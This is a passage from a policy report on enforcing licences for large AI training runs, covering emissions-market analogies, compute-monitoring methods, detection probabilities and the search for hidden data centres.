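In theory, more students should have lied and the price should have fallen further. At a price of about $70, leaving one unit out of a report gained a student about $45 on average and cost $21 in expected fines. (Stranlund and colleagues put the gain at over three times the cost, but they used the $42 minimum penalty from their theory instead of the $60 that students risked.) The first prediction holds only loosely here, and a regulator watching the price could have missed that a quarter of the reports were false.

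An authority that doesn't know the future permit price could tie enforcement to it. Stranlund et al. (2019), in *Tying enforcement to prices in emissions markets*, found that violations almost disappeared when the chance of an audit rose with the average price. Raising the fine with the price reduced violations but didn't end them. Some student participants sold permits cheaply, presumably to bring the fine down. Restiani and Betz saw no clear sign of this in their price-linked scheme. With training licences, the temptation to push down the price would be considerable, because a lower price would save a developer money on its licence and weaken the penalty for evasion.

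### Sulphur dioxide and carbon

The US sulphur dioxide programme began in 1995 and required power plants to hold an allowance for each ton they emitted. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which started in 2005, covers carbon dioxide from power stations, factories, flights within Europe and, since 2024, shipping.

| | US sulphur dioxide programme | EU ETS |
|---|---|---|
| Permit price | $100 to $200 a ton for most of the first decade, with a peak of about $1,600 in late 2005 | About €75 a tonne on a recent official valuation |
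| Fine | $2,000 a ton in 1990, rising with inflation | €100 a tonne in 2013, rising with inflation to roughly €135 now |
| Missing permits | The regulator deducts them from the next year's allocation | The company surrenders them the next year |
| Monitoring | Meters in smokestacks | Company reports, which independent verifiers check |
| Compliance | Nearly perfect | Over 99% of the allowances due from shipping for 2024 |

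The sulphur dioxide programme is the clearest success, with near-perfect compliance. Murphy and Stranlund attribute this mainly to the meters, which recorded emissions almost continuously, and the systems that transmitted their data. False reporting could also lead to criminal charges, according to Stranlund and colleagues.

The price moved as it should under strong enforcement. It rose roughly tenfold by late 2005, when power companies expected tighter limits, and fell below a dollar by 2012, after newer rules had made the old allowances almost worthless. The fine changed only with inflation, and at about $3,000 it was well above the peak price. Scarcity set the price throughout, so the price contained almost no information about enforcement. This history also doesn't show whether a $500 fine would have worked as well, since the meters and the duty to make up shortfalls were in place the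 whole time.

In Europe, the gap between the price and the fine has narrowed. Stranlund and colleagues wrote in 2011 that the €100 minimum fine far exceeded permit prices. More recently, the European Commission valued 20 million allowances at around €1.5 billion, or €75 each, which makes the fine about 1.8 times the price. If the price rose much further, a fine alone would cap it. But a company that misses its target must also surrender the missing allowances the following year, and the authorities publish its name.

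Prices then fell by 29% over three months in early 2026, according to *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving*, by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA). ESMA links the fall to energy costs, market conditions and differing expectations about future rules. It also found no major concerns about the market's transparency. A licence authority could easily mistake such a fall for a collapse in enforcement.

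The shipping figure comes from Agence Europe, a news service that covers the EU institutions. It is encouraging, because 2024 was the industry's first year in the system and ships are harder to monitor than power stations. But it compares the allowances companies surrendered with those they owed for their declared emissions, so a company that under-reported its emissions without being caught would count as fully compliant. The weakly audited students had the same combination of adequate permits and false reports.

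### Fish quotas in New Zealand

Fishing is harder to monitor than smokestack emissions because most of it happens out of sight. New Zealand has managed its main commercial fisheries with tradable quotas since 1986. A fisher who lands more than their quota covers can buy extra catch rights afterwards or pay the government a charge, called the deemed value, for each extra kilogram.

The fisher doesn't have to make up the excess out of next year's quota, so the charge does act as a ceiling on the price of catch rights. The government therefore tries to set the charge above the market price of the rights. For many species, the charge also rises as the excess becomes a larger percentage of the fisher's holdings. In Hatcher's analysis, this sort of relative penalty can make cheating firms pay more for quota than the extra fish is worth.

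If the charge is higher than the price of the fish, a crew that exceeds its quota loses money by bringing the excess ashore, and does better to throw it overboard and not report it. Researchers led by Glenn Simmons at the University of Auckland estimated in 2016 that New Zealand's total catch from 1950 to 2010 was 2.7 times the official figure, largely because of unreported catches and discards. The government disputed the estimate, and more than half of the period came before the quotas. But when the government later put cameras on inshore boats, crews' reported discards rose by nearly half, which suggests that they had previously left many out.

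Unreported catch should lower the price of quota, since nobody buys rights for fish they plan to hide. This effect is difficult to isolate because fish stocks and export prices also change from year to year. The fishery is better evidence of how penalties affect honest reporting. A licensed developer charged ruinous amounts for a small declared overrun would have a reason to falsify its compute records, which is another argument for charging only a modest premium on honestly declared overruns.

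### New York taxi medallions

New York City has limited the number of yellow cabs since 1937 through medallions, transferable permits that now number about 13,500. In 2014, a medallion sold for over $1 million. By 2018, after the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft had expanded, the price had fallen below $200,000.

Most of the new drivers were working legally. A medallion gives a cab the exclusive right to pick up people who hail it in the busiest parts of the city, while the app companies' drivers held the city's separate licences for pre-booked cars. The apps made booking a car nearly as quick as hailing one, so the exclusive right was worth much less, and catching every illegal taxi in New York would not have restored the medallion's price.

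In the notation used for training licences, V fell for reasons that had little to do with q. The equivalent of Uber would be a much better lawful alternative to a licensed run, such as a greatly improved model below the threshold or legal training in a country outside the scheme. A developer that had paid $9 billion for a three-year licence could then lose most of that money even if no one broke the rules.

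Competition from the apps was only part of the reason medallion prices fell. Years of easy lending had also inflated them beyond what drivers could earn, and many owners were left with debts they couldn't repay. In 2018 the city stopped issuing most new licences for app-based cars, which extended the cap to the competitors. Holders of expensive training licences would probably press for a lower compute threshold in the same way, whether or not the smaller models it covered were dangerous.

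### From emissions to training runs

The experiments give some reason to expect that better detection would raise the price of training licences, and that a fine only slightly above the price would be too low. But an authority can't use them to predict how much the price would change. The students typically earned $10 to $30 for a session and had no shareholders, rivals or reputation to consider. Their unexpected honesty is weak evidence that a developer would be honest when it could gain billions of dollars by cheating.

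The most important difference is measurement. A regulator knows where the power stations are and can put a meter in each smokestack. The closest equivalent for AI would be the self-recording chips described earlier, though smuggled chips might lack the recording device. Until such chips are widely used, training licences would be more like fishing quotas than sulphur dioxide allowances, because the authority would depend heavily on what developers chose to report.

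A duty to make good the missing permits could still help deter unlicensed training. In the six-developer example, with a detection probability of 0.3, a licence costs $2.5 billion and the fourth developer trains without one. If a caught developer also had to buy a licence the following year and surrender it unused, and the licence price stayed the same from year to year, the ceiling on that price would rise to about $3.6 billion. The price would then return to its scarcity level of $3 billion, and the fourth developer would comply.

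But the duty wouldn't repair the damage as it does for pollution. A company that emits an extra tonne of carbon dioxide this year and a tonne less next year leaves the atmosphere in almost the same state as if it had kept to its limit. If an unlicensed run produces a dangerous model and someone copies it, cancelling a run next year doesn't remove the copies. The duty suits small overruns by licensed developers, who could give up the same number of FLOP from their next allocation.

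The number of firms also affects how high compliance needs to be. The EU ETS covers thousands of sites, so total emissions barely change if a few cheat. With six developers, a 96% compliance rate like the one in the well-audited experiment would leave a 22% chance that at least one evaded in a given year, assuming each decided independently. Over five years, the chance would be about 71%. If a single unlicensed run could cause a disaster, an authority would need a far higher compliance rate than a pollution market does.

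## How could an unlicensed run be recognised in a known data centre?

When compute is declared, the authority knows where the chips are and who owns them, but it still has to find out what they did. A hall of 20,000 chips could spend a month on one large training run, on fifty small runs that need no licence, or on answering users' questions. The authority has six main kinds of evidence to tell these apart:

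| Evidence | What it can show | Who must cooperate | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and customer records | Who rented which chips, for how long, and the most compute they could have used | The cloud provider | Providers already keep most of them | Customers' identities and the size of their projects |
| Power and network measurements | Whether the chips' activity resembles training, and which chips worked together | The site's owner | Tested on small groups of chips and in simulations | Possibly the model's design |
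| Records kept by chips | Which model a chip was working on | Chip makers, the chips' owner and the developer | Design stage | Few, if the records are encrypted |
| Inspections | Whether the equipment matches what the owner declared | The site's owner | Possible now | Whatever inspectors see |
| Re-running part of a declared job | Whether the job was what the developer claimed | The developer and a data centre both sides trust | Needs more research | Code, data and the model itself |
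| Staff reports | What a run was for and who ordered it | At least one employee | Possible now | Anything the employee knows |

Most of the technical methods are not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that governments could eventually check compliance in six largely independent ways. Three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work) and need little preparation. The other three rely on chip features, network taps or sensors, and violators could probably get around them until much more research is done. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also expect most methods to need years of development, but add that physical access to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology.

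Both studies assume that the violator has a government's resources. An authority that licenses companies in its own country should have an easier job, because it can demand documents and inspect buildings.

### Cloud records and customer checks

Many developers rent their chips, and the companies that rent them out need detailed records to bill accurately. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these records to enforce AI rules. Multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed and the rental time gives the most compute a customer could have used. A customer that rents 20,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 days can perform at most 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The billing records alone therefore rule out a run above 10^26 FLOP on those chips, but not one above 10^25 FLOP, which would be possible even at 40% of the rated speed.

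Customers can't easily falsify billing records, because the provider creates them, but they can more easily give a false name or address. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers adopt the stricter checks that banks make on high-risk clients, such as finding out who ultimately owns a company. Few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run, so providers could investigate each of them thoroughly.

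Providers don't normally look at a customer's code or data, so they can't see whether the chips worked on one model or many. But they often record power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. A provider that saw this pattern could compare it with what the customer said it was doing, and report the case only if it had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

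This evidence is much weaker when the developer owns the data centre or has a close partnership with the provider, as many leading AI companies do. Heim and colleagues warn that both sides in such cases have an unusually strong incentive to collude on false reports. The authority would need evidence from sources that neither side controls.

### Telling training from other work

Each step of a training run has three parts: the model processes some data, the chips work out how each parameter contributed to the errors, and the chips update the parameters. Inference, when a finished model answers users, involves only the first part. The other two use extra energy and change how the chip draws power, so sensors can often detect training without access to the model.

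In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed reliable classification of chip workloads as an open research question. Several teams have since tested it:

| Test | Where the readings came from | Result without disguise | Result against the hardest disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | The chips' built-in sensors, on machines with up to eight chips | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% accuracy |
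| Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* | A probe on one chip's power cable | 97% accuracy | 48–88% of training detected, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* | A simulated power meter for a whole data centre | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms | At least 87% detected over a day, with 0.1% false alarms |

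The built-in sensors are cheap and reveal little about the model, but the owner could falsify the readings because the owner's software reports them. Rahman and Tajdari's method therefore needs chips that protect the readings from tampering. An outside probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it. The probe may also expose trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical measurements revealed a model's design and parameters.

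A power meter for the whole site is easier to install. Large training runs alternate between heavy computing and communication about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. The meter would also flag other work with a similar rhythm. The results come only from simulated data, so real data centres may be harder to monitor.

Disguises can also be expensive. In small-scale training, the only kind that prevented detection by power meter required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. At that rate, disguising a run that uses $500 million of computing would add at least $465 million to the concealment cost, E, which was $300 million in the earlier examples.

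**False alarms.** In Rahman and Tajdari's main test, the classifier caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other jobs. If a provider checks 1,000 large jobs and only one is secret training, it can expect about 31 false alarms and one correct alarm, so a flagged customer is probably innocent. Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of reporting a customer to a regulator.

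Classifiers can also fail on unfamiliar workloads. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers to new recordings. One detected all three runs in which training was hidden alongside inference, but it also labelled every sample of a model processing users' prompts as training. The other mislabelled only 2.4% of those samples but completely missed one of the hidden runs.

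In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, so much of the run can look like ordinary service to customers. If a run uses 10^26 FLOP and 80% of that goes to producing answers, a classifier that counts only the updates would put the run at 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Rahman and Tajdari's list of training runs has no category for reinforcement learning, so their accuracy figure is little evidence of how accurate a classifier would be here.

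Reinforcement learning usually follows the main training run, so the dispute described earlier about counting later work applies here too. Even a perfect classifier would show only that training took place, but a licence depends on how much compute went into one model. Ten lawful runs of 10^25 FLOP could produce much the same readings as one unlicensed run of 10^26 FLOP.

**Comparing activity with a declaration.** Kimpson's own method avoids some of these problems by checking whether a chip is doing the work its owner declared. The authority first records the chip's electric current during permitted work, then looks for deviations from that pattern. On one chip, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

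At that rate, a site with 100,000 monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The authority would have to respond only when thousands of chips set off alarms together. That seems reasonable for detecting large runs, but nobody has shown that it works at this scale.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. If the recording omits a type of permitted work, the monitor usually raises constant alarms, which reveal the problem. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may raise no alarm about later training. Kimpson recommends that the authority supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training work. Reinforcement learning would probably still be hard to detect, because producing answers for training could closely resemble declared inference.

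**Limiting the network.** Scher and Thiergart consider restricting the connections between chips especially promising. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but a very slow link to everything outside. The slow link could carry text to and from users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange in a big training run. The authority could require this in data centres whose owners say they only run finished models. It would need to inspect the cables and equipment but not the customers' code.

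### One run at several providers

A developer could divide a run among several cloud providers so that none sees a total above the threshold. If four providers each supply a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run, each sees only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer could use the providers one after another, passing on the partly trained model, or all at once, combining the results at intervals.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) argues that the authority could detect both arrangements, because fewer than ten providers can support frontier training. Each provider would check its customers' identities and report their large jobs to a regulator, identifying them by code number instead of name. The regulator could then add up each customer's jobs.

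The conclusion depends heavily on providers sharing these records, which Seferis and Fist say happens only partly today. Providers in different countries would also have to share them, and a developer could still rent chips through companies that appear unrelated. The identity checks therefore matter as much as the technical data.

Without shared records, network traffic might reveal which sites are working together, but this method is becoming less reliable. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes how sites training a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Such infrequent contact is harder to notice than the constant traffic of an ordinary training run.

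A regulator could also investigate a customer before its total compute use crosses the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record how fast a customer uses compute as well as how much it has used. A customer that computes at the rate of a frontier run for two weeks and then closes its account would be worth investigating, even if its total was small.

### Chip records and random checks

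An authority could learn more if the chips themselves kept records. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early and influential design. ("Chinchilla" is the name of a language model.) It has three steps:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model parameters in the chip's memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
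3. Inspectors choose chips at random and ask the developer to match each snapshot to a transcript. The two sides then check that training as described in the transcript would really have produced those parameters.

A snapshot that matches no transcript suggests an undeclared run. One that matches the transcript of a run above the threshold shows that the developer needed a licence. Inspectors would see only hashes of the snapshots and transcripts. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it doesn't reveal the file's contents, so the developer could keep its model and data secret.

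Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because a large run leaves traces on many of them. Suppose 1% of the records would reveal a violation. Each random check then has a 99% chance of missing it, and 300 independent checks find at least one incriminating record with probability

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of records that are incriminating, not on the size of the data centre. If 5% are incriminating, 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if only 0.1% are, inspectors need about 3,000 checks for the same chance.

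The calculation fails if its assumptions are wrong:

- **The records may be false.** If the developer can alter all the incriminating records, even a million checks will find nothing. If inspectors recognise only half of them, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.
- **The checks may not be independent.** Chips in the same rack usually work on the same job. If inspectors take 30 records from each of ten racks, and the unlicensed run used 1% of the racks, the chance of finding it is only about 10%.
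- **The sample may not be random.** The developer must not be able to choose the chips, learn of the choice early enough to prepare, or claim that the awkward ones are broken.
- **Some chips may be missing from the list.** Random checks of declared chips reveal nothing about a run on chips the owner has hidden.

Checks can also wrongly flag honest developers. If each valid record has a 0.1% chance of appearing not to match its transcript, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false mismatch. A single mismatch should therefore lead to more checks rather than a penalty.

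Shavit presented the design as an unfinished system, with a set of problems for researchers to solve. Chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips by 2023, many without the security features the design requires. The guarantee processors described earlier could keep similar records, but they are also unfinished.

### Re-running declared work

A developer might claim that its chips spent a month on lawful work when they were really training a large model. The authority could test the claim by repeating a few randomly chosen parts of the declared job and comparing the results with the developer's records.

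These checks also help the authority calculate how much compute remains unexplained. Suppose a site runs 50,000 A100 chips for ten weeks, or 500,000 chip-weeks. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 53,000 chip-weeks at full speed. If inspectors can confirm how the chips were used for 90% of the time, the remaining 50,000 chip-weeks are too few for such a run. If they can confirm only 80%, the remaining 100,000 are enough. The authority would have to add up the unexplained time across all of a developer's sites, because the developer could split a run between them. It would also have to check that the declared jobs needed as much time as the developer claimed.

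Confidentiality is a serious obstacle, because whoever repeats the work needs the code, the data and part of the model. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating the work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order" between rival countries. A domestic regulator might find this easier to arrange, though companies would still worry about theft and about officials who later take jobs with their competitors.

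### Inspectors and staff

Inspectors can use existing technology to count chips, compare the network cables with the declared layout, install cameras and read purchase records. A visit can show that the owner's account is incomplete, for example if inspectors find 30,000 chips where the owner declared 20,000. This doesn't require a workload classifier, but it also can't reveal what the chips did last month.

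*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists precedents for closer supervision. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any site in a member country, which cannot refuse them, although no country has yet used this power. The paper is about limits on AI research, but resident inspectors would probably suit training licences better. A large training run lasts for weeks and uses equipment that is hard to move, whereas a researcher can test a new idea on a few chips.

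An engineer may know things that sensors can't detect, such as that two apparently separate jobs were training the same model, or that a manager ordered staff to describe a training run as inference. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A company could limit how many know by telling most of its staff that it had a licence.

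Inspectors might uncover violations that nobody reports by questioning staff separately, since their accounts may be inconsistent. But employees can be mistaken, hold a grudge or misunderstand the licence, so their reports are most useful when they identify chips, dates and documents for inspectors to examine. A confidential channel used only to report possible violations would reduce the risk to trade secrets.

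### From suspicion to proof

Most of this evidence would give the authority a reason to investigate but would not justify a penalty by itself. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an inquiry and may have an innocent explanation. The monitor raises the same alarm for training, for undeclared scientific computing, and for a chip that runs training computations but discards every update, so that no new model results.

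To punish a developer for an unlicensed run, the authority would have to prove that the work formed a single run, that its compute exceeded the threshold, that no licence covered it, and that the accused company was responsible. Network data and chip records can connect thousands of chips to one model, and billing records can show who rented them. But billing records show only the most compute the chips could have supplied, so the authority would also need training logs or measurements of what the chips did. Messages and testimony from staff are probably the best evidence of intent, which matters if only deliberate concealment carries the heaviest penalties.

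The detection probability, q, covers this whole process, so it can be far lower than a classifier's accuracy. Suppose sensors flag 90% of unlicensed runs, investigators find the run in 60% of those cases, and 55% of the resulting cases end in a penalty. Then q is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.55, or about 0.3. Sensors that flag 99% of unlicensed runs would raise q only to about 0.33. Raising the share of cases that end in a penalty from 55% to 70% would instead raise q to about 0.38, which in the six-developer example is just enough to deter the fourth developer and restore the licence price to $3 billion. An authority in this position would gain more from better records and investigators than from better sensors.

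The law could also make the proof easier by requiring developers to account for their compute. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation. A licensing law could punish a developer for failing to explain how it used a large amount of compute, even if the authority can't prove that the developer trained a model. The penalty would have to be close to the one for an unlicensed run, or a guilty developer would destroy its records. But honest companies also lose data, so the law would need to allow for small gaps and equipment failures, and require backup copies that the developer can't alter.

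## How likely is it that a hidden data centre would be found?

A developer that wants to train without a licence may use undeclared compute, meaning chips the authority doesn't know about. To find them, the authority has to search for buildings, purchases and people. No published study appears to have measured how often such a search would succeed. Nobody needs a licence to train a model yet, so there are no convictions to count, and a count of convictions would miss any run that stayed hidden.

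Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that outsiders could find most sites with the computing capacity of at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, provided the owners aren't trying to hide them.

### Signs of an undeclared site

Large data centres are visible long before they open. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes how the research institute compares satellite images with permits and hardware specifications to estimate a site's capacity. Free, low-resolution images show builders clearing land, and Epoch AI can count the cooling units in sharper ones. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. But those sites left records, such as permits, that a secret project would try to avoid, and a small project could move into an existing building.

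Electricity use could also reveal a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW), and that only around 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 MW. A utility could look for customers whose demand stays high day and night, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also fit this description. At 1 MW, so do large hospitals and cold stores, and at 0.1 MW a data centre is hard to distinguish from a vast number of ordinary businesses. Utility records would not reveal a data centre whose owner generates its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that some aircraft carriers have reactors that produce up to a few hundred megawatts of electricity, so a government might be able to power even a very large site in secret.

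Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which the site has to remove. A 10 MW data centre needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US survey in which 43% of commercial buildings above roughly 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Towers beside a small building are therefore suspicious. A 1 MW site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. Thermal images might also show whether a building is in use. SatVu, a satellite company which sells such images, claims it can take them day and night at a resolution of 3.5 metres, according to DataCentreNews UK.

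Chip purchases can be traced even if the building is hidden. Astral Codex Ten gives the price of an H100 as about $40,000, so 10,000 would cost $400 million, and few companies make comparable chips. US rules from January 2026, part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, require chipmakers to check their customers' identities and physical security. However, sales records may show who owns the chips but not where they are, and small orders attract less attention.

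Finally, someone who works on a hidden data centre could reveal it. A smaller site needs fewer builders, technicians and guards, so fewer people could give it away. The team that designs the model probably doesn't shrink as much, so researchers may be the best source of information about small sites.

The table shows how quickly sites of different sizes could reach the two thresholds that most laws and bills use. It assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s.

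| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–130 MW | Large chillers or cooling towers | 3 days | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large chillers or cooling towers, unusual on a small building | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hotel | 10 months | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 8 years | 80 years |

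A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is therefore hard to enforce by searching for buildings, because a site with 3,000 H100-equivalents would reach it in about three months. Reaching 10^26 FLOP in the same time would take about 30,000 H100-equivalents, and a site of that size is much easier to find.

### Where the figure of 10,000 comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory divide the enforcement of an international AI agreement into three problems. The authority must prevent misuse of the chips it monitors, ensure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find existing undeclared chips. They sort the policies in eight earlier proposals by problem and find that most of the attention has gone to the first.

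They consider the first two problems manageable. If inspectors can't tell what monitored chips are doing, they can still cut the power. Governments could track every new chip from the factory or, as a last resort, halt production, because the industry is concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Nobody can build a secret factory for frontier chips today. If tracking worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

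That search becomes unmanageable as sites get smaller. The figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents comes mainly from a test of Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Since 10,000 H100 chips use about 10 MW, Koopmanschap and Barten set the limit at that number of chips. Their analysis of cooling equipment suggests why smaller sites would be missed.

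Four missed sites are not much evidence. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be well below 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of 200,000 large buildings (invented figures), inspectors would have 2,000 buildings to rule out.

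The limit also depends on how efficient the chips are. Scher and Thiergart report that performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold each year. At that rate, 10 MW would power roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents in five years. A search for power and cooling equipment will therefore miss more computing each year, even if the search doesn't get worse.

Koopmanschap and Barten have no comparable test for deliberately hidden sites. They judge that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

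Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Only 15% of the total are in the large sites that Epoch AI has mapped. Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, about 1.1 million have Chinese owners and the rest belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of how many chips are hidden.

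### Smuggled chips

Smuggling gives some idea of how well governments track chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even people who study this trade closely are unsure of its size by more than a factor of ten.

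In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a smuggling case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. If 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, they would be worth $5.6 billion at $40,000 each, so this case is equivalent to about 3% of that year's smuggling. That is not an estimate of the detection rate, because there have been other prosecutions and investigators may catch more of the 2024 shipments later, but it gives little reason to assume that the rate is high.

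In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese buyers were paying black-market prices roughly 50% above US prices for servers containing Nvidia's B200 chips. If a developer hiding a project had to pay the same premium on chips that normally cost $40,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost an extra $200 million and 100,000 would cost an extra $2 billion. In the earlier example, where the licence and compliance cost a total of $2.5 billion, a $2 billion premium would remove most of the saving from evasion. However, the developer could spread the premium over several runs by reusing the chips. The premium also wouldn't deter a developer that had been refused a licence for a $10 billion run.

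Many smuggled chips probably sit in ordinary Chinese data centres, whose owners are breaking US export rules but have little reason to hide the chips from their own government. A licensing authority with power over the buildings in its own country should find chips more easily than US officials trying to follow them abroad.

### Could a secret project catch up?

The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A would put nearly all AI chips in monitored data centres, is more optimistic. As Astral Codex Ten describes the plan, the United States and China could locate about 98.5% of existing chips from customer records and building sizes. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centres that countries could declare.

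The group thinks a determined government could hide some chips. A comment on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* quotes the group's estimate that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the deal. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody finds them later.

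The group mainly argues that a hidden project would be too slow. It estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Legal projects would have far more chips, and Astral Codex Ten reports that the hidden one would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The group's modelling puts the chance of a hidden project matching top human experts in all areas before 2040, without being detected, at around 10%.

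That forecast depends on a guess about how much computing power a secret project would need. If a new method needed far less, 1.5% of the world's chips might be enough. The AI Futures Project says its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

The forecast also addresses a different problem from a licensing authority's. Plan A can tolerate some hidden chips as long as they don't let a secret project win the race, whereas a single unlicensed run above the threshold breaks a licensing rule. At 40% of their rated speed, 1.5 million H100-equivalents working together would perform 10^26 FLOP in about two days. A secret project could be too far behind the leading companies to catch up and still train a model that the authority would have refused to license.

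The chips might not need to be in one building either. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that developers could use distributed training to evade rules that assume frontier runs need large, detectable sites. It recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing as countermeasures. The largest decentralised run so far has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten. If such runs grow, chip records and human sources will matter more than satellites for detecting them.

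### Combining weak signals

Several weak signals can add up to a reasonable chance of discovery. Suppose satellite images have a 30% chance of exposing a hidden site within a year, purchase records have a 20% chance, and staff have a 20% chance (the percentages are invented). If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.55.

The true figure is lower if the same precaution defeats several signals. For example, an owner that bought an existing data centre through a front company might avoid both new construction and purchases in its own name. If that made the first two signals useless, only the 20% chance of detection through staff would be left.

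Signals can also overlap because some owners are more careful than others. Suppose half of evaders are careful and have a 5% chance of being detected by each signal, while the careless half have chances of 55%, 35% and 35%. The averages are still 30%, 20% and 20%, but the authority finds 81% of the careless evaders and 14% of the careful ones, or about 48% overall. An authority that judged its performance by the sites it had found would see mostly careless owners and would probably overestimate its chance of finding the others.

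The chance of discovery also depends on how long the site must stay hidden. If the chance is 55% over a year and spread evenly, it is only 18% over three months, which may be long enough for a training run. Over three years it would be 91% if a site not yet found still faced a 55% chance each year. In practice, a site that has stayed hidden for a year is probably better hidden than average, so later searches are less likely to succeed. Rewards for whistleblowers may help, because a former employee can report a site long after the run has ended.

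The detection probability, q, also depends on how often a discovery leads to a penalty. If 55% of hidden sites are found and 55% of those cases end in a penalty, q is about 0.3. Proof would be easier if the law also required owners to register any site above a certain size, with a similar penalty for failing to do so. An unregistered hall of 10,000 chips would then be strong evidence by itself. If 90% of discoveries led to a penalty, q would rise to about 0.5 without any improvement in the search.

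### Falling costs and the frontier

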